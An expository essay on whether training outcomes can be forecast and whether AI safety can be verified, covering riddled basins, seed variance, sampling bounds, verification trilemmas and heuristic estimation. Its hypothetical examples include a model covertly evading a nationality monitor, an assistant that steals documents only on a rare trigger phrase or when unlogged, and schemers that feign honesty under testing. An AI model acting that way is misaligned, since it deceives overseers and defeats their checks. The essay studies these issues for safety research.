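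It can be hard to tell which kind a given model is. Smith and colleagues discuss a model that summarised loan applications and earned rewards for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe the disfavoured applicants more critically, and the monitor didn't detect this. The model may have been planning to deceive the monitor, or it may just have acquired a habit of writing harsher summaries for some people. To find out, researchers would have to change what they tell the model about the monitor and see whether its summaries change too.

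Smith and colleagues conclude that researchers lack examples they can confidently call strategic deception. They also conclude that planting such behaviour in a model doesn't solve this, because the same doubts arise about what that model believes and wants. Investigators do sometimes discover behaviour that nobody planted. One of Anthropic's agents noticed that Claude Opus 4 tended to drift into "spiritual bliss" in some conversations. But the model did not try to hide this, so the discovery is weak evidence about whether the same agent would have noticed a hidden goal.

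## Can the result of a training run be known without running it?

Investigators can examine the weights only after the company has trained its file assistant, but the company might want to know earlier whether the training will give the assistant a hidden goal. This question is decidable if a program can recognise a hidden goal in the result, because a training run is a finite list of calculations that the company can carry out.

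A model is only a file of numbers, so carrying out the training calculations, even on a sealed computer, creates the assistant the company was worried about. A forecast is worth having only if it takes much less computation than the run.

### Computations with no shortcut

Stephen Wolfram, a physicist and software developer, calls a process computationally irreducible if nobody can find its result with much less work than going through the steps. His best-known example is Rule 30, which starts with one black cell in the middle of a row of white cells and adds new rows underneath. A new cell is black if, of the three cells above it, the left one is black and the other two are white, or the left one is white and at least one of the others is black. The column below the first black cell looks random, and Wolfram thinks there is no quick way to find the color of, say, its billionth cell.

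Under a slightly different rule, a new cell is black if exactly one of its upper-left and upper-right neighbours is black. This pattern also looks intricate, but anyone can work out a cell in the billionth row directly from the binary digits of its row and position. So an intricate pattern does not prove that the process behind it is irreducible. Wolfram's claim about Rule 30 is a conjecture, and in 2019 he offered a prize for settling whether finding the nth cell of the column takes effort at least proportional to n.

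The closest rigorous result is the time hierarchy theorem, which Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns published in 1965. It implies, for example, that computers can solve some problems in about n³ steps on inputs of length n, but not in n². The proof resembles the one for the halting problem. Suppose a forecaster could compute what any program prints within its first t steps, using only about √t steps. We could then write a program D that runs the forecaster on D's own text, with t set to a trillion (or more, if the forecaster's own text is very long). This takes about a million steps. D then prints "no" if the forecast is "yes", and "yes" otherwise. D finishes long before its trillionth step, so the forecast is wrong. Therefore, no forecaster can save this much work on every program.

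Neither idea shows that training has no shortcut. D defeats the forecaster because D contains it, whereas the training of a file assistant contains no forecaster. Some training runs do have shortcuts. If a model is a weighted sum of its inputs and the error is the squared difference from the right answer, a formula gives the weights after any number of steps, so a forecaster can calculate the weights at the trillionth step without calculating the earlier ones. In 2018, Arthur Jacot, Franck Gabriel and Clément Hongler found a similar description of training for idealised networks with infinitely many units in each layer.

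At the other extreme, Emmanuel Abbe and Colin Sandon showed in 2020 that gradient descent on specially designed networks can imitate any efficient learning algorithm. A forecaster that worked for every architecture and all starting weights would have to predict nearly arbitrary computations, and the time hierarchy theorem suggests that it couldn't predict all of them with much less work than running them. Training a real assistant falls between these extremes, and nobody has proved how much of the work a forecaster could skip.

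### Complexity results about training

Several theorems show that training is hard in some sense, but they concern tasks other than forecasting a run. In 1988, Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest proved that determining whether a network with only three units can perfectly fit a given set of examples is NP-complete. In 2021, Mikkel Abrahamsen, Linda Kleist and Tillmann Miltzow proved that finding the best weights for certain two-layer networks is as hard as determining whether a system of polynomial equations has a solution in real numbers, which is probably harder than any NP-complete problem.

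These results are about finding the best possible weights, which gradient descent is not guaranteed to find. It runs for a certain number of steps, each of which takes a known amount of computing time, and the company uses the weights it ends with. The forecaster has to predict those weights, which never takes more computation than the run itself, however hard it would be to find better ones.

John Fearnley, Paul Goldberg, Alexandros Hollender and Rahul Savani (2021) studied the points where gradient descent stops because no small change improves the score. They proved that finding such a point is as hard as any problem that belongs to both of two classes. One class contains problems that a search can solve through repeated improvements, and the other includes finding an equilibrium in a game. Researchers know of no efficient method for the hardest problems that belong to both. The result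 holds even for functions of two variables, so training a network with two weights could in principle be hard in this way.

The difficulty arises only if someone wants the stopping point to very high precision. In the worst case, gradient descent takes about 1/s² steps to reach a point where the slope is below s. That is about a million steps for a slope of 0.001, but 10²⁰⁰ for a slope of 10⁻¹⁰⁰. Developers don't need that much precision, and they often stop while the weights are still changing. The theorem also allows any stopping point as an answer, whereas a forecaster needs the one a particular run would reach.

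*Learnability can be undecidable*, published by Shai Ben-David and colleagues in 2019, gives the example of a website owner who has seen only a sample of visits. The owner wants to show an advertisement to a group of people who will make up as many future visits as possible. In the mathematical version, each visitor is a point on a line, and the learner must choose a finite set of points. The paper proves that a learner can succeed with a fixed number of examples only if there are finitely many sizes of infinity between that of the whole numbers and that of the points on a line. The standard axioms of mathematics neither prove nor refute that there are finitely many.

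"Undecidable" here means that the axioms don't settle one statement, not that no algorithm answers a whole family of questions. The learner in the theorem may be any mathematical function, including one that no computer could calculate, and the points on the line have infinitely many digits. A computer can store only finitely many numbers, and for those the learner exists. The theorem shows that no single measure like the VC dimension can determine what is learnable in every setting, but it has no bearing on what a given training run will produce.

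### Riddled basins

In *Fractal basin geometry and the limits to predictability and reproducibility* (2025, revised 2026), Ly and Gong come closer to the forecaster's problem by studying how much the result of a training run depends on tiny differences in the starting weights.

An attractor is a state, or a set of states, that a process approaches in the long run. Its basin of attraction is the set of all starting points that lead there, just as a river's basin is all the land that drains into it. In training, a starting point is a complete list of initial weights.

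In most basins, a small error in a starting point well inside the border doesn't change the outcome. A basin is riddled if the region around each of its points, however small, contains a nonzero volume of starting points that lead elsewhere.

To measure this, let f(ε) be the probability that two runs end at different attractors when their starting weights differ by at most ε. For small ε, this probability is often proportional to a power of ε:

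```
f(ε) ∝ ε^φ
```

The power φ is the uncertainty exponent. As *Basin entropy* (2016) explains, it is 1 for smooth borders, less than 1 for fractal borders (which have detail at every scale), and 0 for riddled basins. To halve f, we have to divide ε by 2^(1/φ). With a smooth border, this means knowing the starting weights twice as precisely. If φ is 0, knowing them more precisely does not reduce f.

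Ly and Gong first trained a network with two neurons and four weights to fit eight random points. If the two neurons ever have identical weights, they receive identical corrections and stay identical. The settings with identical neurons form a plane in the four-dimensional space of all possible weights. A second plane contains the settings in which the neurons are exact opposites. In each run, the weights either end up near one of the planes or grow without limit.

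The network's basins are riddled if the learning rate, which determines the size of each step, is large. At a learning rate of 2.7, weights that reach the first plane keep moving chaotically on it. The plane attracts most nearby settings but repels them at some points, and a run that passes such a point can leave for another outcome. Because the motion is chaotic, runs from everywhere in the basin can come close to these points, so starting settings that lead to another outcome are scattered throughout the basin. Ly and Gong didn't locate the repelling points exactly, but inferred that they exist because nearby settings moved away from the plane on average in 28.9 per cent of the 32-step stretches.

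Ly and Gong estimated an exponent of 0.080 from 10,000 pairs of runs for each value of ε. Since 1/0.080 is about 12.5, halving the uncertainty about the outcome requires starting weights that are about 5,800 (2^12.5) times more precise, which they describe as "almost 4 orders of magnitude". Cutting the uncertainty to a tenth would take about three trillion times more precision. At a learning rate of 0.1, the same network showed no riddling.

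### Larger networks

In their main experiment, Ly and Gong trained a 12-layer image classifier with 12,036 weights to recognise handwritten digits, using a training set in which half of the labels were deliberately wrong. During training, some neurons in the last hidden layer shrank to almost nothing, and Ly and Gong treated each combination of vanished neurons as a separate destination. They found 1,772 destinations from a grid of starting points, and the starting points that led to different destinations were thoroughly mixed together.

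Around one starting point, the exponent was 0.000 ± 0.002 across ten orders of magnitude of ε. Even if the true value were 0.002, halving the uncertainty would take 2⁵⁰⁰, or about 10¹⁵⁰, times more precision. Two runs that differed only in the last binary digit of one weight still had a 47.7 per cent chance of reaching different destinations.

Two networks with different weights may still give the same answers, so Ly and Gong also measured churn, the share of inputs on which two trained networks disagree. They fitted an exponent to churn in the same way.

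| Network and task | Learning rate | Average churn | Exponent for churn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, half the labels wrong | 0.1 | 2.9% | 0.00 ± 0.01 |
| Digits, correct labels | 0.1 | 3.5% | 0.02 ± 0.01 |
| Digits, correct labels | 0.001 | 0.4% | not given |
| BERT, film reviews | 0.00005 | 27% | −0.001 ± 0.004 |
| BERT, film reviews | 0.0000001 | 0.1% | not given |

BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, learned here to tell favourable reviews from unfavourable ones. Its churn, the share of reviews on which two networks disagreed, was 27 per cent, which is high for a question with two possible answers. When two networks disagree on such a question, one of them is wrong, so the networks must have been wrong on at least 13.5 per cent of reviews on average. Some of the churn may therefore come from runs that learned the task badly.

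Ly and Gong trained about 500,000 networks with various architectures, training algorithms and data, and found similar signs of riddling in each setting. In most settings, a low learning rate made the results reproducible, but the networks trained less well.

These experiments are still very different from training a large language model. Measuring an exponent takes tens of thousands of runs, which is why the main network is so small. The BERT test covered only fine-tuning, a short extra round of training on a pretrained model. Ly and Gong satisfied the theoretical conditions for riddling only in the model with four weights. For the larger networks they claim only behaviour consistent with riddling, and the churn exponent doesn't measure basins. The destinations may also change if training continues beyond the 30 passes through the data that they used.

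Cohen and Gilmore (2026), in *ConwayNet*, repeated the test on a small digit classifier with a different training algorithm. When half the labels were wrong, churn levelled off at about the value Ly and Gong had reported. Unlike Ly and Gong, they found that the network was far from riddling when the labels were correct. They also tested a version in which a fixed rule adjusts each unit's output according to nearby activity in the layer's input. With half the labels wrong, this version had about a thirtieth of the ordinary network's churn and higher accuracy (94.7 against 91.7 per cent). Developers may therefore be able to make runs more reproducible without giving up performance.

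Riddling also doesn't make the result of a run unknowable. Starting weights on a computer have finitely many digits, and the forecaster has all of them. If the examples come in a fixed order and the arithmetic is deterministic, the run gives the same weights every time. Riddling does rule out forecasts that rely on approximation. A forecaster who rounded the weights, combined several steps into one or trained a simplified network would introduce small errors, and any of them could change where the run ends up. An exact shortcut, like the formula for weighted sums, would still work.

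In practice, developers train on graphics processors, which may add numbers in a slightly different order each time. In a riddled basin, even a full trial run would then be a poor predictor of the weights a second run produces. Developers can avoid this problem by keeping the model from the trial run.

### Do unpredictable weights mean unpredictable goals?

The company doesn't care which neurons vanish. In the digit experiment, nobody could have predicted from approximate starting weights where a run would end up, but it was easy to predict that the network would recognise digits. Excluding runs in which all the weights shrank towards zero, the networks on the grid classified an average of 97.6 per cent of test images correctly, wherever they ended up.

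Developers already forecast some results of large training runs from much smaller ones. According to its 2023 technical report, OpenAI forecast how well GPT-4 would predict text from a collection of code, using runs with at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power. But the honest assistant and the scheming one could reach the same average score, so a developer also needs to know whether runs that look the same in testing behave the same elsewhere.

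*BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (McCoy, Min and Linzen, 2019) gave early evidence that the result of a training run can be hard to predict. The researchers trained BERT 100 times to recognise whether one sentence follows from another. All runs started from the same pretrained model and differed only in the order of the examples and the starting weights of a small final component. Every model scored between 83.6 and 84.8 per cent on new examples of the usual kind. But accuracy ranged from 0 to 66.2 per cent on pairs such as "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor", which contain the same words although neither follows from the other.

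Some of the models had learned a little grammar, while others mostly checked whether the words matched. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes a later finding that the two groups lie in separate basins. Nobody showed that these basins are riddled, but the random seed, the number that sets all the random choices in a run, alone determined which strategy a model learned. The same could happen with an honest and a scheming strategy. However, the models varied this much in only one of the six main categories of unusual sentences and were reasonably consistent in the other five.

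The training data can determine whether runs agree. In *Sometimes I am a Tree*, Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024) trained small language models to turn statements into questions, using 50 seeds for each dataset. Every training example could be solved by moving either the first auxiliary verb or the main clause's auxiliary. For a sentence like "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", only moving the main clause's auxiliary gives the correct question, "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?"

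All the models were perfect on sentences like those in training. When the data also included statements to copy that had a clause in the middle, as the unicorn sentence does, the models strongly favoured the correct rule. Without such statements, none of the 50 runs learned it. A forecaster who knew this pattern could have predicted the rule from the data without tracking the weights. With some mixtures of statements with and without such a clause, though, runs that settled on a rule scored near either 100 or 0 per cent on the unusual sentences, depending on the seed. Other runs kept switching between the rules during training, so their behaviour also depended on when training stopped.

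Larger language models show a similar mixture of agreement and disagreement. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) trained models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights, with nine new seeds for each size. *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (2025) reports that, at the largest size, the runs with seeds 3 and 4 had sudden jumps in error and ended up as outliers. A forecaster who had seen only the other seven runs at that size might not have expected this.

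*Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compares the next-token probabilities of models trained from different seeds. Early in training the models quickly become more alike, then move apart, and later slowly converge again. Larger models reconverge faster, and the smaller ones never reconverge. This is encouraging for forecasts about large models, but the models agreed less on rare tokens than on frequent ones, and a hidden goal might show only in rare situations.

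Models can also behave alike while differing internally. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) reports that the smallest models from different seeds improved similarly at telling apart the meanings of ambiguous words, but the parts of the network most important for this were in different layers. A forecaster could therefore predict the ability without knowing where in the network to look for it. In *From Parallels to Divergence* (2026), three seeds gave similar results on most of 34 grammatical tests under 96 training conditions. On a scale from 0 to 1, the gap between the best and worst seeds averaged 0.061, with a median of 0.020. The gaps tended to be larger on tests that were difficult for the models.

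Fine-tuning can be less stable. In *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025), accuracy on COPA, a test of causal reasoning, had a variance of 12.83 over five seeds, or a standard deviation of about 3.6 percentage points. Part of such variation can come from the choice of test questions. In *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023), the error rates of 1,000 fine-tuned copies of the smaller BERT model had a standard deviation of 0.80 points on the test set, but an estimated 0.21 with an unlimited supply of questions. For the larger BERT model, the figures were 2.24 and 2.08, so its runs did differ in ability.

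None of these studies measures anything like a goal. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) come somewhat closer in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* They trained three language models with 7 to 8 billion weights on answers to opinion surveys. For political questions, they varied the share of answers that matched the majority view of Democrats, rather than that of Republicans, from 0 to 100 per cent in steps of ten. All three models followed the majority in the data and exaggerated it when they answered directly. On questions the training hadn't covered, their answers shifted in the same direction, but less strongly.

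The training method mattered more than the choice of model. When a model already leaned towards one party, further training to imitate a balanced set of answers brought it back to the middle, but training on a balanced set of comparisons between better and worse answers barely changed its leaning. A forecaster who knew the data, the methods and their order could therefore have predicted which way a model would lean without calculating any weights.

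Such a forecast can fail if the data don't show the preference. Liu and colleagues also trained smaller models on the outputs of models with a political preference, using ordinary tasks with no explicit opinion questions, and the smaller models still acquired the preference. If the company trained its assistant on another model's outputs, someone who read only those outputs might not foresee what the assistant would learn. The forecaster would also need to know the other model's preferences.

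Examining a model before a short final stage of training may help predict the result. Fine-tuning on a narrow kind of bad behaviour can make a model behave badly in many unrelated situations, which researchers call emergent misalignment. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) reports that a model's internal activity on the test questions, recorded before fine-tuning, could be used to predict how well aligned its answers would be afterwards. The researchers also tried different learning schedules and found no strong examples of runs that learned the narrow task equally well but behaved better elsewhere.

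This kind of forecast takes much less compute than a training run, but someone must first fit the predictor to scores from models that have already gone through the fine-tuning. The scores measure misbehaviour that models display openly. A scheming assistant would score well on the same questions, so a predictor fitted to them would forecast good behaviour for it.

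## Do probabilistic predictions escape the impossibility results?

A company could predict how often training produces a scheming assistant, for example in at most one run in a hundred, rather than what a single run will produce. This forecast doesn't contradict Rice's theorem or the other impossibility proofs, because it doesn't classify any particular assistant, let alone every possible program.

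A probabilistic forecast escapes the impossibility results because its probability refers to a stated population, such as all training runs of one kind, and because it may be wrong about individual members of that population. Allowing a checker to be only probably right about each program is not enough. Suppose a checker tosses coins and, for every program, answers the halting problem correctly with probability at least two thirds. We could go through the possible results of its coin tosses, adding up the probability of each answer until one passed one half. That would be an ordinary algorithm for the halting problem, which is impossible, so no such checker exists.

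### What a sample can show

Suppose the company trains 300 assistants that differ only in their random seeds, examines each one and finds no schemer. If a proportion p of such runs produces schemers, the chance of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which is about 4.9 per cent for p = 0.01 and lower for any larger p. Statisticians would therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below about 1 per cent.

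If n trials produce no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n, so a bound of one in a million requires about three million trials without a failure. If one of the 300 assistants is a schemer, the bound rises to about 1.6 per cent.

This calculation works for networks of any size, even if someone has scrambled their weights with cryptography. It requires only that the trials are independent draws from the right population and that the company can recognise a failure.

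### Failures per request and failures per run

A company can measure how often one assistant mishandles requests, or how often training produces a bad assistant. Testing one assistant on many requests gives little evidence about the second rate. If the company trains one assistant and tests it on three million typical requests without a failure, it has good evidence that this assistant fails on fewer than one typical request in a million. But it has seen only one training run, and from one good run it can conclude with 95 per cent confidence only that fewer than 95 per cent of runs produce a bad assistant.

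Testing many assistants briefly doesn't work either. Suppose every run produces a schemer that steals documents on one request in a thousand. If the company tests 300 of these assistants with one request each, it has a 74 per cent chance of seeing no theft. To have a 95 per cent chance of catching each schemer, it would need about 3,000 requests per assistant, or 900,000 in total.

The company can afford that many requests, but it could hardly afford to train a large language model 300 separate times. It could instead fine-tune one pretrained model 300 times. These runs would show how often fine-tuning goes wrong from that starting point, but if pretraining had already produced a hidden goal, all 300 assistants might share it.

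This kind of counting still works when basins are riddled, meaning that tiny changes to the starting weights alter the outcome. Similarly, it is easy to estimate how often a coin lands heads, even though nobody can predict a single toss.

### Zero and almost zero

Sampling can also estimate a rate that isn't close to zero. About 18,500 random requests are enough to estimate any assistant's failure rate to within one percentage point, with 95 per cent confidence. This sample size is the same whether there are a million possible requests or 10^4,699.

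But an estimate of 0 per cent, give or take one point, fits both an assistant that never fails and one that fails on a single request. With the twenty-bit codes, a sample of 18,500 random requests would miss a single bad one about 98 per cent of the time. With 100-bit codes, finding it by chance would take about 10³⁰ requests. This is why finding out whether a network ever misbehaves can be NP-complete, even though estimating how often it misbehaves is easy.

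Yao claims that the hardness of verifying perfect safety carries over to small error rates. The proof again uses a system that acts safely when its input makes a logical formula true. A formula with m variables has 2ᵐ possible inputs, so the error rate is either zero or at least 1/2ᵐ. Confirming that the rate is below 1/2ᵐ therefore means confirming that it is zero, which is already known to be hard. The proof does not apply to higher thresholds.

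Yao nevertheless claims that no one can verify that a system meets a tolerance of one error in a billion, which society might demand of a powerful system. The theorem covers only tolerances below 1/2ᵐ, and one in a billion is below 1/2ᵐ only if m is at most 29. A formula of that size has at most about 537 million inputs, which a computer can check one by one. For larger formulas, where checking every input becomes infeasible, the theorem covers only tolerances below one in a billion.

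Another problem is that, at any tolerance, nobody can efficiently tell whether the true rate is above or below the limit if the two are extremely close. Developers can avoid this by requiring a margin, so that the test only has to separate systems well below the limit from systems above it.

Three billion trials without a failure would support a bound of one in a billion on the failure rate. Yao imagines an AI system that makes a thousand decisions per second, which at that rate would fail about every 11.6 days. The same system would complete three billion trials in 35 days, and a thousand copies would need less than an hour. Running the trials is therefore feasible, but making them resemble real use and judging each decision correctly are much harder.

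### Trials that have to end

Sampling also requires each trial to finish. TEST, the program that simulates another program and steals the documents once that program finishes, ignores its input, so its failure rate is either 0 or 100 per cent. If the simulated program is still running after a million steps, the tester doesn't know which rate is correct. The tester can estimate how often TEST steals the documents within a million steps, but no method can estimate, for every such program, how often it eventually steals them.

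Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, uses a time limit to make a safety question answerable. The question is whether an AI agent is corrigible, roughly meaning that it lets people correct it or switch it off. In the definition he adopts, a corrigible agent

- shuts down when asked;
- doesn't stop people from pressing the off switch;
- doesn't try to get itself switched off;
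- makes sure that any agents it creates also accept shutdown;
- otherwise pursues its assigned goal.

Nayebi designs an agent with separate rewards for qualities such as deference and truthfulness, weighted so that the task never outweighs them. He then considers what happens if an attacker rewrites the agent. Using a version of TEST, he proves that no algorithm can decide, for every agent and environment, whether the probability of a violation is above zero.

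He concludes that overseers must restrict the agents they allow, accept statistical guarantees, or rely on several layers of incentives, detection and response. He thinks people are unlikely to restrict the agents, so he looks for a check that works for any agent over a limited number of steps. He claims that a randomised algorithm can perform this check in polynomial time, and that the owner can prove the result without revealing the agent's weights.

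As stated, the claim is stronger than sampling can support, because it concerns agents whose probability of misbehaving within the time limit is exactly zero. Suppose an agent receives random bits from its environment, assigns them to the variables in a logical formula, and resists shutdown if they make the formula true. Its probability of misbehaving is zero only if no values make the formula true. A fast check that worked for every such agent would therefore solve NP-complete problems quickly, which few complexity theorists think possible. Sampling does support the weaker claim that we can distinguish agents that never misbehave within the time limit from agents that do so in, say, at least one run in a thousand.

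### Agarwal's trilemma

Agarwal argues more generally that no verifier can be sound, complete and tractable at once, though it can have any two of these properties. A sound verifier never certifies a misaligned system, a complete one never rejects an aligned system, and a tractable one runs in polynomial time.

Her argument rests partly on the NP-completeness and undecidability results already described, which she calls the "semantic barrier". She also describes a "statistical barrier", which arises because a fast verifier can try only a limited number of inputs. For any such set, there may be an aligned system and a misaligned one that behave identically on every input in it, so a sound verifier has to reject both. This is a mathematical version of Arvan's argument about untested conditions.

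She illustrates it with systems that take a number between 0 and 1 and output 1 if it is above a threshold θ, and that count as aligned if θ is at most 0.05. A verifier that tries only the inputs 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9 can't tell a threshold of 0.04 from one of 0.06.

But a verifier that reads the system's one parameter can see the threshold. A verifier that can't read it could still try the input 0.05, which settles every case except a threshold of exactly 0.05. Agarwal's general lower bound for this example avoids the problem by choosing the alignment requirement after the verifier has chosen its inputs, whereas a real verifier knows the requirement in advance. She also claims that the statistical barrier would remain if NP-complete problems turned out to be easy. This is true for a verifier that sees only outputs, but if those problems were easy, a verifier with access to the weights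 could quickly answer the questions about ReLU networks that Katz and colleagues studied.

The statistical barrier therefore limits testing, but not every fast method of verification. The trilemma still holds for the hardest networks because of the semantic barrier, assuming NP-complete problems have no fast solution.

Agarwal describes what is possible when developers give up one of the three properties:

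| Property given up | What developers can still do | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Tractability | Verify a network completely against a precise requirement | May take exponential time |
| Completeness | Certify good behaviour for a limited range of inputs | Real inputs may fall outside the range |
| Soundness | Limit the probability of certifying a misaligned system | Nobody has a reliable standard for checking that probability |

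She tried the middle option on a network with two inputs and 32 hidden units. The network was supposed to output at least 0.5 whenever both inputs were between 0.5 and 1. With a simple version of the layer-by-layer limits that α,β-CROWN calculates, she could certify up to 49 per cent of this region, but the limits were too loose for larger parts. This doesn't rule out a better result from another fast method. The network was right on only 95 per cent of a grid of test points, so it may not have met the requirement everywhere, and slower solvers can handle networks of this size.

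The 300 training runs are an example of giving up soundness. Agarwal thinks all current methods of evaluating alignment give it up too. She recommends that anyone making a safety claim state which property it gives up, what it covers and what it doesn't cover.

### Almost all programs

Some theorists have asked whether undecidable problems are hard for typical programs or only a few strange ones. *Universality and Almost Decidability* (2015) calls a set almost decidable if an algorithm can decide membership for a share of cases that approaches 100 per cent as the cases get larger.

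Hamkins and Miasnikov prove in *The halting problem is decidable on a set of asymptotic probability one* (2013, first published in 2006) that an algorithm can decide halting for almost all Turing machines whose tape has an end on one side, if we count the machines by their number of states. In a machine with very many states, the first few steps almost always lead to states that the machine hasn't used before. Half of the possible instructions for a new state move the head left and half move it right, so the head wanders at random, starting at the end of the tape. Such a random walk is certain to step off the end eventually.

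For nearly every large machine, running it for as many steps as it has states is enough to see this happen. The same method answers some other undecidable questions for nearly all machines, such as whether a machine gives answers for only finitely many inputs.

The proof doesn't work if the tape is infinite in both directions, because the head then has no edge to fall off. Hamkins and Miasnikov left that case open and called it unsatisfactory that the result depends on such a detail. They could show only that a simple check determines whether the machine halts for at least 13.5 per cent of large machines, those with no instruction to stop.

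They also point out that if we count every text as a computer program, almost every program is trivial, because it contains a syntax error and won't run. Valmari's *Asymptotic Proportion of Hard Instances of the Halting Problem* (2013) calls this kind of effect "an anomaly stealing the result". His own example is a version of C++ in which a program stops immediately unless the first half of its text consists of spaces. Programmers could still write anything they wanted in this language, and the programs they actually wrote would be as hard to check as before. But a checker that only looked for the spaces would be right about nearly all possible programs.

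A rate for typical AI models is likewise useful only if it refers to the models that a particular training process produces. A network with randomly chosen weights would almost certainly produce gibberish and have no plan to steal documents, but that is not evidence that the trained networks companies sell are safe. Pessimists can make the opposite mistake. Yao drew 50,000 simple decision rules at random, found that only 0.372 per cent met a safety threshold, and took this as evidence that safe systems are rare. Yao also argues that if only one of the 2^(2ᵐ) possible yes-or-no functions of m bits is safe, safe functions are vanishingly rare. But the functions that correctly recognise cats are also vanishingly rare by this count, and training finds good approximations to them.

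### Objections to sampling

A pessimist can accept the arithmetic and still doubt that the company can label its 300 assistants correctly. If its test recognises only a fraction s of schemers, 300 clean results bound the rate of schemers at 1 per cent divided by s. If s is 22 per cent, which was the AuditBench agent's success rate against the models that were hardest to investigate, the bound is about 4.5 per cent. If s is 1 per cent, the results don't bound the rate at all. A test that also wrongly flags 2 per cent of honest assistants would flag about six of 300, and the company would have to find out whether any of them was a real schemer.

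The company could estimate s by planting hidden goals in some assistants and counting how many the test finds. But a schemer that arose in ordinary training may differ from these, and it would try to look honest during the test. This is the missing standard in Agarwal's table. Estimating a rate therefore still requires deciding from the weights whether an assistant is a schemer, but the problem is easier because the detector only has to catch a known share of schemers, not all of them without error.

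Rare triggers are another difficulty. An assistant might steal documents only when it reads a particular ten-word phrase, which millions of ordinary requests would probably not contain. The resulting bound would be correct for ordinary requests, but someone who knows the phrase could cause a theft at will. If the assistant instead steals only when the log is off, the company would have to test it under conditions it can't distinguish from being unwatched.

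Yao makes a related point about training. Developers need at least about a million independent real-world cases to see an event that happens in one in a million cases, and some disasters are too serious to wait for. Developers can stage examples instead, but only of disasters they have thought of.

A sample also describes only the population it came from. If 300 small models contain no schemers, this may be because small models can't work out that they are in training. A larger model may be able to, and the earlier bound doesn't apply to it. Researchers can look for a trend across models of increasing size, but a trend gives little warning if scheming requires an ability that none of the sampled models has.

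Finally, even a low rate of scheming may be too high. If each training run has a 1 per cent chance of producing a schemer, a hundred independent runs have a 63 per cent chance of producing at least one. That risk may be tolerable for a file assistant that the company can replace, but not for a system whose first failure would be irreversible.

### Estimating without proof or sampling

Proofs about large networks are usually infeasible, and sampling misses rare events. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit research group, is looking for a third method, which would use a network's structure to estimate how often it behaves a certain way. ARC is basing this method on how mathematicians guess at quantities they can't calculate.

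*Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) gives an example about prime numbers. Let N be a billion, and consider the trillion whole numbers that follow e^N, which has more than 400 million digits. About one number in a billion is prime at this size, so we can expect about 1,000 primes among the trillion. We can be quite confident that there are between 500 and 2,000, although proving this might require an infeasible search.

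A heuristic estimator would be an algorithm for this kind of reasoning. It would take a mathematical expression and a set of arguments about it, and return a best guess. In another of their examples, the expression is the sum of the sixth decimal digits of √101, √102, …, √120. Without further information, each digit is 4.5 on average, so the estimate is 20 × 4.5 = 90. A proof that the first digit is 5 raises the estimate to 90.5. Proofs for all twenty digits bring it to 78, the exact sum.

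The estimator starts from a presumption of independence, treating parts of a calculation as unrelated until an argument shows a connection. Suppose the file assistant copies documents only when three of its units are active together, and each is active on one request in a thousand. If the units are independent, the assistant copies documents on one request in a billion, so an ordinary sample would almost certainly miss it. If an argument shows that two of the units are always active together, the estimate rises to one in a million.

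This example also shows how the method could fail. The units of a scheming assistant would work together, and an estimator that didn't account for this would greatly underestimate the danger. The estimator doesn't look for arguments itself, so its estimates are only as good as the arguments that people or other programs supply.

Christiano and colleagues propose that a reasonable estimator should be unable to predict its own errors. Before it is given the proof about √101, for example, its prediction of its next estimate should equal its current estimate, 90. If it predicted a higher estimate, its current one should already have been higher. The researchers also consider a more measurable standard, which requires the errors to average out over a stated set of problems and to be unrelated to certain simple predictors. For one task, estimating the average product of several related random quantities,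 they prove that computing an estimator of a simple form that meets this standard is #P-hard, which means at least as hard as counting all the solutions to an NP-complete problem. Complexity theory therefore limits this method too, at least when the standard is exact. Approximate versions are feasible under some assumptions.

In 2024, Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton of ARC tried more modest methods on small language models, estimating how often the models would produce particular words that were too rare for ordinary sampling. One method searched for inputs that led to the rare word and corrected the estimate for that selection. Another extrapolated from the model's scores on ordinary inputs. Both did better than ordinary sampling, and the search did best. In late 2025, ARC described a more concrete research goal of estimating networks' outputs from their structure more accurately than sampling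 could with the same amount of computing.

### Does every rare property have an explanation?

Heuristic estimation can reveal a rare danger only if a suitable argument exists. ARC's computational no-coincidence conjecture is a precise version of the hope that such an argument exists. In *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, Dunbar and Aaronson (2025) explain the conjecture as a way to measure the limits of interpretability, the study of how networks work internally.

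The conjecture is about reversible circuits, which are chains of simple operations that can be undone step by step. Each circuit C turns a string of 3n bits into another string of the same length. C has property P if no input ending in n zeros produces an output ending in n zeros.

For a random circuit, this would be an extraordinary coincidence. There are 2²ⁿ inputs that end in n zeros, and each has about a 1 in 2ⁿ chance of giving an output that also ends in n zeros, so we would expect about 2ⁿ such outputs. For n = 10, that is 1,024, and the chance of getting none would be about 1 in 10⁴⁴⁵ if the outputs behaved like independent random strings.

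The conjecture is that there is a polynomial-time verifier V, which receives a circuit C and a proposed explanation π, such that:

- for every circuit that has P, V accepts some explanation;
- for 99 per cent of random circuits, V accepts no explanation.

The 1 per cent allowance matters because P is a claim about all inputs of a certain form, and nobody knows how to give a short proof of such a claim for every circuit. Under the conjecture, an explanation only has to show that the circuit has some structure that most random circuits lack, rather than prove P. If someone has scrambled the circuit, the explanation might include the secret key.

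Dunbar and Aaronson think the conjecture, if true, may be evidence that rare behaviour leaves a detectable structure. If it is false, inscrutable circuits may be common, and we should expect to find them inside AI models too. But even if it is true, there could be an explanation that nobody can find in a reasonable time. The conjecture also concerns a property that random circuits almost never have, while training may produce hidden goals quite often.

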